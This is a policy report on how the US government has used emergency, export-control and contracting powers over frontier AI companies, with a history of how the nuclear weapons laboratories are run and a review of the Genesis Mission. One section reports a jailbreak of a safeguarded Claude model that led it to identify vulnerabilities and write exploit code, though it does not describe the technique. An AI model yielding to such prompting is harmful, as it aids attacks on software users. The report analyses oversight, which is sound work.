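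The Defense Production Act is best known for letting the president make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. It also lets him demand information from industry, and the Biden administration relied on that power for its 2023 rule on reporting large training runs. Trump revoked the order containing the rule in January 2025. Hegseth's February 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic went further, because the company did not sell the unrestricted version of Claude he wanted. It is unclear whether the president can use the Act to make a company build a new product, and Hegseth never carried out the threat.

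A secrecy order is harsher but narrower. It applies to inventions in patent applications, and AI companies mostly protect their training methods as trade secrets rather than patenting them, so an order could cover little of their work. A company under an order might also not be free to say so, so the absence of public cases is weak evidence that no AI company has received one.

Export controls were enough to shut down a product, even though they concern only foreigners, because a company that sells over the internet seldom knows its customers' nationality.

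### The order on early access

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May after inviting top AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives several agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must also design a voluntary arrangement in which developers can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose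 those partners together with the government.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order gives the government no power to stop a release, whatever it finds. The test covers cyber capability alone, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon would not qualify.

The order also includes defensive measures. It sets up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and it tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures are close to the resilience work that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

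The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for releasing them. But the order left in place the powers Congress had given the Commerce Department in other laws, and ten days later the department used one of those laws to demand a licence.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. She also points out that "trusted partner" has no published criteria, although firms with that label get the most advanced models first. To address the first problem, she proposes that federally funded research and development centres assess the standards, with cleared officials still making the final decision. Contractors run these centres under long-term agreements to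 meet a government agency's research needs. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for funding. But the ones she names work for the Defense Department, which also includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

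### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

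Fable 5 had already been through something like a pre-release review. The US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic had warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

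Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower trick for prompting Fable 5, which led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The researchers' report reached the government.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, telling it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the requirement, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone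 that evening. Its other models stayed available.

Over the weekend, a senior government official complained that Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). On Monday 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.

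Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, easing the restrictions for the first time. He had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The exemption covered named organisations and the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense only if the government cared more about who used a model than about what the model would refuse to do.

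On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

The facts behind the order are still in dispute. Anthropic tested the Amazon technique's results against other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI. If that is right, foreigners denied Fable 5 could get the same capabilities elsewhere. But *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by lawyers at Mayer Brown on Mondaq, summarises press reports that described the bypass as opening up unrestricted capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks on them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the finding minor.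 Still, it named the models it had tested, so others could check the comparison, whereas the government published no technical case.

A more charitable reading of the government's decision is that officials worried about the next jailbreak. Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's capabilities, and only the safeguards keep the public from using them. A small breach three days after launch might reasonably have made officials doubt those safeguards. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That counts against the charitable reading, though Anthropic is the only source here for CAISI's view.

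### What Anthropic gave in return

Lutnick described the terms broadly, saying Anthropic would tell the government when it saw malicious use, search for security risks and deal with them, and help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Anthropic says it has trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding requests. It says it will give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working alongside the evaluators. It also says it will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, share its reports on misuse before publishing them and take part in the new clearinghouse. It plans to set aside staff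 and a large amount of compute for joint research, and to work with other companies on a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so some of its commitments were to continue that work. The compute, the dedicated teams and the early access to its reports go well beyond anything in the June order. Because Anthropic wrote the list, it is hard to tell which items the government insisted on and which the company offered voluntarily.

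The company also proposed a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The score would depend on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill and effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. In June, the industry had no agreed measure of severity and the government had no agreed threshold for acting, so a shared scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about.

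The settlement fits the idea of soft nationalisation because the government gained influence over how Anthropic tests and releases models without buying a stake in the company. But the change was less gradual than the idea suggests. The government went from a voluntary scheme to a worldwide shutdown in ten days, then dropped the compulsory part within three weeks and left the promises in place.

Another developer let the government influence a release without being publicly ordered to. On 26 June it announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mondaq does not name the developer, but the description fits OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6. The developer called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the order's framework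 and a repeatable process for later releases. It may have preferred a cautious start anyway, but the government had also just shut down a competitor's product.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department controls exports mainly by requiring licences for listed goods, software and technical knowledge. It can also tell a single company, by private letter, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters are fairly routine, especially for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they often precede a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world. The letter was also the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to HSF Kramer's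 *License to model* (2026).

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation against exports that may end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for a rule that treats Canadian civilians the same as Russian intelligence officers.

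The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Claude. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. The department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough. A person using Fable 5 types a question and gets an answer, while the weights, the source code and the model's design stay on the company's servers.

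Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal much of the model. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of extracting its models' abilities this way. The essay offers a good counterexample from ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes, with much work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing a program a release of its source code, the possibility of distillation probably should not make sharing a model's answers a release of the model.

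The department's earlier opinions also weigh against the letter. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in 2026. Mondaq adds that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

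*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more sympathetic to the government, calling its authority plausible and the facts unclear. Rozenshtein published it on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg made the letter public, so he could not judge the provisions Lutnick had chosen. He has also suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and identified no such item.

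The government's claim is strongest for the model weights, because giving them to a foreign employee looks much more like handing over technology than answering a customer's question does. Yet Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement in the first round of relief.

Other laws might not have served him better. The Treasury's sanctions rules cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", and a court might well decide that an AI model's answers qualify. The Biden administration had planned a rule creating an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, saying it stifled innovation.

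No court has ruled on whether the Commerce Department exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made that argument among others when it sued on 23 June, but the withdrawal of the restrictions a week later may leave a judge with little to decide. Anthropic never sued over the shutdown, although it had fought the supply-chain-risk designation in two courts. Investors had recently valued the company at more than $900 billion, and weeks earlier it had filed confidentially to go public. A lawsuit might have taken months, while an agreement brought the product back in under three weeks. The government can therefore gain a lot from a power that might not survive in court, as long as companies have more to lose by suing than by negotiating.

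### The missing middle ground

William Reinsch, who ran export controls as an under secretary of commerce, sees an old dilemma in the episode. Weak controls let rivals obtain military technology, but strict ones cut off the sales that pay for the next generation of products and encourage foreign buyers to find or build substitutes. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, which he wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists night-vision equipment, satellites, encryption and semiconductors as earlier examples. He doubts that better safeguards can settle the matter, because no technical fix lasts. He prefers that the United States out-innovate its rivals, although that does not address misuse of the models it already has.

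*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a trusted, standard way to assess models. The June events support this view. Anthropic fixed the particular fault by training a classifier, and an order to do that within a few days might have dealt with the Amazon report while most customers kept working. The 26 June exemptions also show that the department could distinguish some users from others once it had a list.

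Secrecy made the response harder to judge. Just Security noted that the order applied to a company already in conflict with the Pentagon, which led some people to suspect that the government was singling it out. There is no public proof of that, but the government also had no public standard it could use to show that it would have treated OpenAI or Google the same way.

Meanwhile, the bureau that handles export licences was doing less of its ordinary work. S&P Global reported that by mid-July the bureau had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. It was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told members of the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

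### What Congress may do

The administration's Super Intelligence Force is due to report around 1 February 2027 and may make the next official proposals. The government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for advanced AI since an executive order in September 2026. The name is not based on a technical finding that today's systems are smarter than people.

The FRONTIER Act and the Remote Access Security Act will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. The FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting rules would give the government more information about what happens inside AI companies. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the legal basis for another order like the one in June.

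The new majority would be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster. Reporting requirements are more likely to pass than strict licensing, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for binding national rules. Congress can also act through the budget, because the Commerce Department needs its approval for the larger enforcement fund. Congress could make that money conditional on published criteria for restricting a model.

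Anthropic itself wants a statute. In its June statement, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Someone would then have to decide what makes a model too dangerous to release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal, calls for the Department of Energy's national laboratories to help set the hazard levels.

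## How a nuclear weapons laboratory is owned, run and paid for

The Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, but almost none of the scientists in them are government employees. At 16 of them, a university, a non-profit or a company hires the staff and manages the work under contract, while the government generally owns the buildings and equipment. This arrangement is usually called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). Three of the 16 (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) are responsible for US nuclear weapons, and proposals for a public-private AI laboratory usually take them as the model.

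### The Army's contractors

In 1942 the US Army took over the effort to build an atomic bomb, under General Leslie Groves. The Army could acquire land and requisition materials, but it had few physicists and had never made plutonium or enriched uranium, which nobody had yet produced in quantity. It therefore owned the main sites and paid outside organisations to run them.

The bomb's designers worked at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the Army had bought out a boys' school. From 1943 the University of California ran the laboratory under an Army contract. The university paid the staff and bought their equipment, although its senior officials did not at first know what the laboratory was for. Groves wanted to make the scientists Army officers. Some of the physicists whom the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, most wanted to recruit objected that military discipline would stifle scientific argument,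 and Groves let the scientists remain civilians. The Department of Energy still uses this contract model, and the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* lists recruitment as one of its purposes.

Los Alamos received about 4% of the Manhattan Project's money. Most of the rest went to industrial plants. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, subsidiaries of Eastman Kodak and Union Carbide each ran one of the two largest uranium enrichment plants. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. DuPont had been accused of profiteering in the First World War, so it accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs and gave up any patents. In return, it wanted the government to cover its losses if something went wrong.

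After the war, Congress moved the work to civilian control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Army's plants, laboratories and contracts. The commission also held a legal monopoly on fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction). Its laboratories passed to a short-lived successor agency in 1975 and to the new Department of Energy in 1977. Since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency inside the department, has managed the weapons laboratories.

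### Who owns what

The US government owns Los Alamos, the Department of Energy has custody of it, and a company called Triad National Security manages and operates it, according to NNSA's *FY 2023 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan*. Triad's three main partners are the University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation. The government owns the land, the buildings, the plutonium and the equipment that Triad buys with federal money. If Triad lost the contract, it would leave these behind, and most of the staff would keep their jobs under a new employer.

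The government also controls the weapon designs, but the operator can own other inventions. Since the 1980s, federal law has let non-profit contractors claim patents on much of what they invent with public money if they give the government a free licence. The law allows an exception for inventions from weapons work.

Legally, Los Alamos is also a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC). These centres must meet special long-term research needs that the government's own staff and existing contractors cannot meet effectively, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*. The Department of Energy has 16 of the government's 39 FFRDCs. All but one of those 16 use a "management and operating" contract, which no other federal agency has the authority to use. The Pentagon or the Commerce Department could sponsor an AI laboratory as an FFRDC, but would need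 new legislation to copy the Los Alamos contract.

In a review for the Department of Energy (2015), an outside commission explained that under this form of contract, the government decides what the laboratory should work on and the contractor decides how to do it. The commission also thought the two sides needed to rebuild their trust. Over the years, federal officials had drifted into supervising individual transactions, partly because they feared being blamed for mistakes. Earlier reviews had repeatedly recommended much the same remedies, with little effect.

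### Choosing the operator

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for about six decades without having to compete for the work. The Department of Energy has historically opened a laboratory's contract to competition mainly when the operator is a for-profit company, the laboratory's mission changes, or the operator performs badly, according to *Contract Reform*, 2003 testimony from the GAO, Congress's auditor. After a run of security and management failures at Los Alamos, the department opened the contract to bids, and in 2006 a partnership that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over.

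That partnership lasted 12 years. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste burst and contaminated an underground repository, because workers at Los Alamos had packed the waste with the wrong absorbent. NNSA withheld about 90% of the fee the operator could have earned that year, and later held a new competition.

Triad won the next contract in June 2018 against three other bidders, according to HigherGov, a procurement database. None of the losing bidders protested the award, Defense Daily reported in *Los Alamos Management Program Moves Ahead Without Protests*. NNSA has since used its options to extend the contract to October 2028.

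### One laboratory's money

Congress funds nuclear weapons every year through the appropriations act that also covers energy and water projects. NNSA divides the money among programmes and sites and authorises specific work at Los Alamos. Triad draws federal funds to cover its costs as it incurs them, so the contract has no fixed price. NNSA originally expected it to be worth up to $25 billion over ten years, according to GovCon Wire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period*. HigherGov now puts the contract's potential value at $48.3 billion.

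Govly's *Definitive Contract #89233218CNA000001*, from another procurement database, lists $35.6 billion of this as already awarded. That averages about $4.5 billion a year over roughly eight years, though recent years were probably higher because the budget has grown. The laboratory has around 18,000 workers, including students and subcontractors.

Triad's own fee for fiscal 2024 was about 1% of the laboratory's average yearly funding. It earned $50.4 million out of a possible $52.9 million, according to *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* (Robbins, 2024), a memorandum by a senior NNSA official. Half of the fee was fixed, and the other half depended on how NNSA graded Triad's work. The grades for fiscal 2025 were slightly lower, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025).

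| Goal | Fee at stake | Grade | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $9.96 million | Very Good | 90% |
| Global nuclear security | $2.85 million | Excellent | 93% |
| Science and technology | $2.85 million | Excellent | 98% |
| Operations, safety and security | $4.27 million | Very Good | 85% |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4.27 million | Good | 75% |
| Leadership | $4.27 million | Excellent | 93% |

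Altogether Triad earned about $25.2 million of the $28.5 million at stake, or 89%. The report praises Triad for delivering the first approved plutonium core for a new warhead almost three months early. But Triad carried out only five of the ten major experiments it had planned at the laboratory's main X-ray facility for testing mock weapons. Many high-priority construction projects ran late and over budget, and NNSA complained of a "lack of urgency". Triad lost about $1.1 million in fees because of those construction problems, and taxpayers paid for the overruns.

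Penalties of this size give Triad little incentive to build faster. It has more to fear from losing the contract, as its predecessor did, and two of its three partners are universities that also care about their scientific reputation. An AI company might have different motives. Triad's entire fee for 2024 would have been about 0.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue as of February 2026.

### Clearances and liability

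Most employees who handle nuclear weapons secrets need a "Q" clearance. The Department of Energy grants it after a background investigation that covers areas including finances, drug use and foreign contacts, and applicants must normally be US citizens. People in the most sensitive jobs, such as those with access to weapons-grade material, also go through the Human Reliability Program, which involves medical and psychological checks and random drug tests. In fiscal 2025 Triad cut the number of people in the programme by 20%, and it plans to increase the cut to 50%, to concentrate on critical positions.

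The citizenship rule would be a serious obstacle for an AI laboratory. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026), Ball writes that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier AI companies, and he doubts that a "Manhattan Project" for AI could employ them. The original project did employ foreigners. Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first reactor, was still an Italian citizen at the time, and a British delegation worked at Los Alamos. One of its members, Klaus Fuchs, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. An AI laboratory could make similar exceptions but would have to accept some of the same risk of espionage.

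The operator also needs protection from lawsuits, since an accident with plutonium could cost far more than its fee. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, the government covers a contractor's liability to the public for a nuclear accident, up to a limit of more than $10 billion. The Department of Energy can fine contractors that break nuclear safety rules, but it cannot fine a non-profit operator more in a year than the operator's fee.

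Price–Anderson would not cover damage from an AI model that broke into a hospital's network. A separate 1958 law lets the government indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous defence work, and it might apply to a laboratory that built models for the military. If the same model were also sold to the public, the government and the company would have to agree on who pays for damage caused by ordinary customers, a question Los Alamos has never had to settle because it does not sell its weapons.

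### A second laboratory

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and President Truman responded by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was pursuing it too slowly and campaigned for another laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed the idea, partly because it would draw scarce experts away from Los Alamos. But the Air Force was threatening to set up its own laboratory, and the commission gave way. The Livermore laboratory opened in California in September 1952, as a branch of the University of California's Radiation Laboratory.

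Livermore's supporters expected a rival to make Los Alamos work faster and try bolder designs, but the early results were embarrassing. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device within two months of Livermore's opening, using a design begun long before. Livermore's first nuclear test, in 1953, was so weak that it left much of the steel tower under the device standing.

Livermore did better with submarine missiles. In 1956 Teller promised the Navy a warhead much lighter for its power than existing ones, which made submarine missiles practical. The warhead entered service in 1960, but inspectors later found that a faulty safety mechanism could have stopped many of the warheads from exploding. The rivalry produced a more ambitious weapon, but it may also have encouraged Livermore to promise more than it could reliably deliver.

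Since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, the rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore has been most useful as a check. Neither laboratory can settle a doubt about an old warhead by exploding one, so each reviews the other's technical judgements. They also share work. Livermore is responsible for designing a new warhead, the W87-1, and Los Alamos makes its plutonium cores.

The two laboratories competed even though the government owned and paid for both, and the University of California operated both for more than half a century. A company formed for the purpose now runs Livermore under the same kind of award-fee contract as Triad's, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2026), and the university is a partner in that company too. This history complicates the case for merging the leading AI companies into a single state project on the nuclear model, because the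 American government had one weapons laboratory for nine years and then paid for a second.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biggest difference between the US atomic programme and frontier AI is who started the work. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* argues that the two are "polar opposites" because the US government initiated and oversaw the whole atomic programme and understood the science involved. Frontier AI companies had private owners, products and customers before most governments took much interest. A state that wanted an AI laboratory like Los Alamos would have to buy those companies, persuade them to take part, or compete with them for staff and chips.

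The government is also the only lawful customer for an American nuclear weapon, so it can control the laboratories through the budget. A company such as Anthropic can refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep selling to everyone else. The government would gain more control over AI companies if it supplied most of their compute, but taxpayers would then pay for compute that investors now fund.

Nuclear material is scarce and easy to count compared with software. NNSA's report on Triad records 73.38 kilograms of certified plutonium oxide against a yearly target of 100 kilograms. Stealing some of it would reduce the stock, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian summary of a Foreign Affairs essay from autumn 2026, makes much the same contrast between nuclear materials, which inspectors can trace, and AI models, which people can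 copy, transfer and adapt. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium because they are expensive, hard to make and needed to run stolen weights, but companies buy them in huge numbers for ordinary business.

From 1954, Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors, which have a commercial use, while the government kept the warheads, which have none. This division was workable because most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, while a weapon typically needs about 90%. AI has no comparable dividing line, and only safeguards separate the public Claude Fable 5 from the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Ball argues more generally that frontier AI is both a weapon and a commercial product.

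In 1945 fairly few people knew how to build the bomb, and most of them worked for the project. The basic methods of AI are public, and thousands of people at competing companies know more recent methods. But even with that much secrecy, the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

Old nuclear weapons also keep their value better than old AI models. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* observes that even a crude, old-fashioned bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI increases gradually. Los Alamos can therefore spend decades maintaining old designs. A laboratory that built AI models would have to produce a better one every few months to stay at the frontier, and the construction delays at Los Alamos suggest that it would find this hard.

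### Gibbons's criticism, and a reply

US officials and advisers have brought nuclear comparisons into AI policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, cites both examples.

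Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks people have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: who has the authority to act, what safety means, and the Manhattan Project framing. She accepts that the analogy is useful up to a point on authority. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Many people are uneasy about one person having so much power in either case.

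But a nuclear launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when its users misuse it. Gibbons cites other experts who say nuclear weapons have no equivalent to a public release. So controlling one decision at the top is not enough. She wants to give the US government time and space to deal with the many threats that advanced AI may pose.

The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people reach for historical analogies in uncertain times because the stories have reassuring endings, such as a nuclear arms race that governments managed to control. The nuclear record is less reassuring, and it gives reason to doubt that state ownership would make an AI laboratory safe. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* points out that state control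 did not prevent nuclear accidents. In 1945 and 1946, two Los Alamos physicists died after separate accidents with the same plutonium core, and the laboratory then stopped doing such experiments by hand. In 2025 NNSA was still criticising Triad for failing to follow operating procedures at its plutonium facility.

Supporters of a public AI laboratory can reasonably reply that they can copy the weapons laboratories' structure without accepting that AI is like nuclear weapons. Ten of the Department of Energy's FFRDCs belong to its Office of Science rather than to NNSA. They study subjects such as particle physics and new materials, publish much of their work and let outside researchers use their equipment. Private operators run these laboratories on long contracts too, so the arrangement does not depend on scarce material or a single military customer. It can suit any long-term research that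 the government wants to direct but cannot easily staff itself.

This reply works better for some kinds of AI laboratory than for others. An FFRDC is supposed to meet a need that existing contractors cannot. Private companies already build frontier models, so anyone proposing a laboratory to build another one would have to explain what those companies could not do. The case is easier to make for a laboratory that tests whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, because the testers would need classified knowledge that the weapons laboratories have and AI companies do not.

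## What the American national laboratories already do with AI

Scientists at the national laboratories already use AI companies' models, including for national-security research. A federal programme called the Genesis Mission is extending this work to all 17 laboratories and to other agencies. The laboratories contribute data, experimental equipment and supercomputers, but they rely on companies for the most capable general models.

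### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Unlike the Manhattan Project, which built a new weapon, Genesis mainly applies AI to existing fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical minerals and chip design. The Department of Energy wants it to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

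The order tells the department to build the American Science and Security Platform, which combines supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. An AI agent is meant to search earlier results, propose a hypothesis and plan a test. A supercomputer then simulates the test or a robotic laboratory carries it out, and the results help train the next model. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs the mission and calls the platform an "internet of science". He predicts that research could go a hundred times faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). That is far beyond the official goal.

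The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computing, 120 days to choose the first datasets and models, and 240 days to review robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, the energy secretary had to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. The department published 26 challenges on 12 February, as Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*. In July it promised grant winners access to the platform, including supercomputer time, companies' models and software for AI agents. This suggests at least part of the system was close to ready, although demonstrating it on one challenge was not a demanding target.

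Companies take part through the Genesis Mission Consortium. By July 2026 it included all 17 laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations. Under the order, the energy secretary must vet outside users and set rules on who owns inventions, including those from experiments an AI directs.

The Department of Energy made its first awards, totalling $320 million, in December 2025. They went largely to its own laboratories, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). A call for applications the following March drew more than 5,000 proposals, according to *Inside the Genesis Mission Summit* by Giacomo Apadula, a funding consultant. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 winners, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87,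 companies 19 and non-profits four. The department could still withdraw an offer during negotiations.

In October it added 12 larger awards worth a total of $159 million, which helped bring the first year's projects to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for example, will build a detailed computer model of its experimental fusion machine to test ways of running it. Most of the 297 projects are less than six months old, so it is too early to say whether they speed up research.

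Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the Genesis Mission projects chosen in July, in fields that include fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes plans for the Pentagon and NNSA to use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon components, including nuclear ones. NNSA will also use AI to trace nuclear material or debris from a nuclear explosion to its source.

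### Appropriated, requested or promised

Press reports attach very different sums to Genesis, partly because the sums measure different things.

| Sum | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | First awards, December 2025 | Appropriated |
| $293 million | Call for applications, March 2026 | Appropriated |
| More than $5 billion | Work by more than 15 federal agencies | Partly from existing budgets, partly dependent on fiscal 2027 appropriations |
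| $1 billion | Five years of joint research with Japan | Promised by the two governments |
| More than $800 million | Support from companies and other partners | Promised, apparently mostly in kind |
| $2.4 billion | Compute said to come from AI companies | Unconfirmed |

The first two sums come mostly from the Department of Energy's regular budget, with some from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. The $5 billion figure caused confusion as soon as the White House announced it. Mark Skinner, writing for the technology-policy group SSTI, wrote that the 278 winning projects would share "up to $5 billion", but the funding call they answered offered $293 million, or about $1 million per project.

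Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, so it is not a new appropriation (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, so part of the increase for AI may come at the expense of other research.

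GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* gives a partial breakdown. The Pentagon expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, together about 30% of the total. The NSF promised $380 million for 20 automated laboratories and up to about $180 million for data. With more than $100 million from NASA, these sums come to about $2.2 billion, less than half of the announced total.

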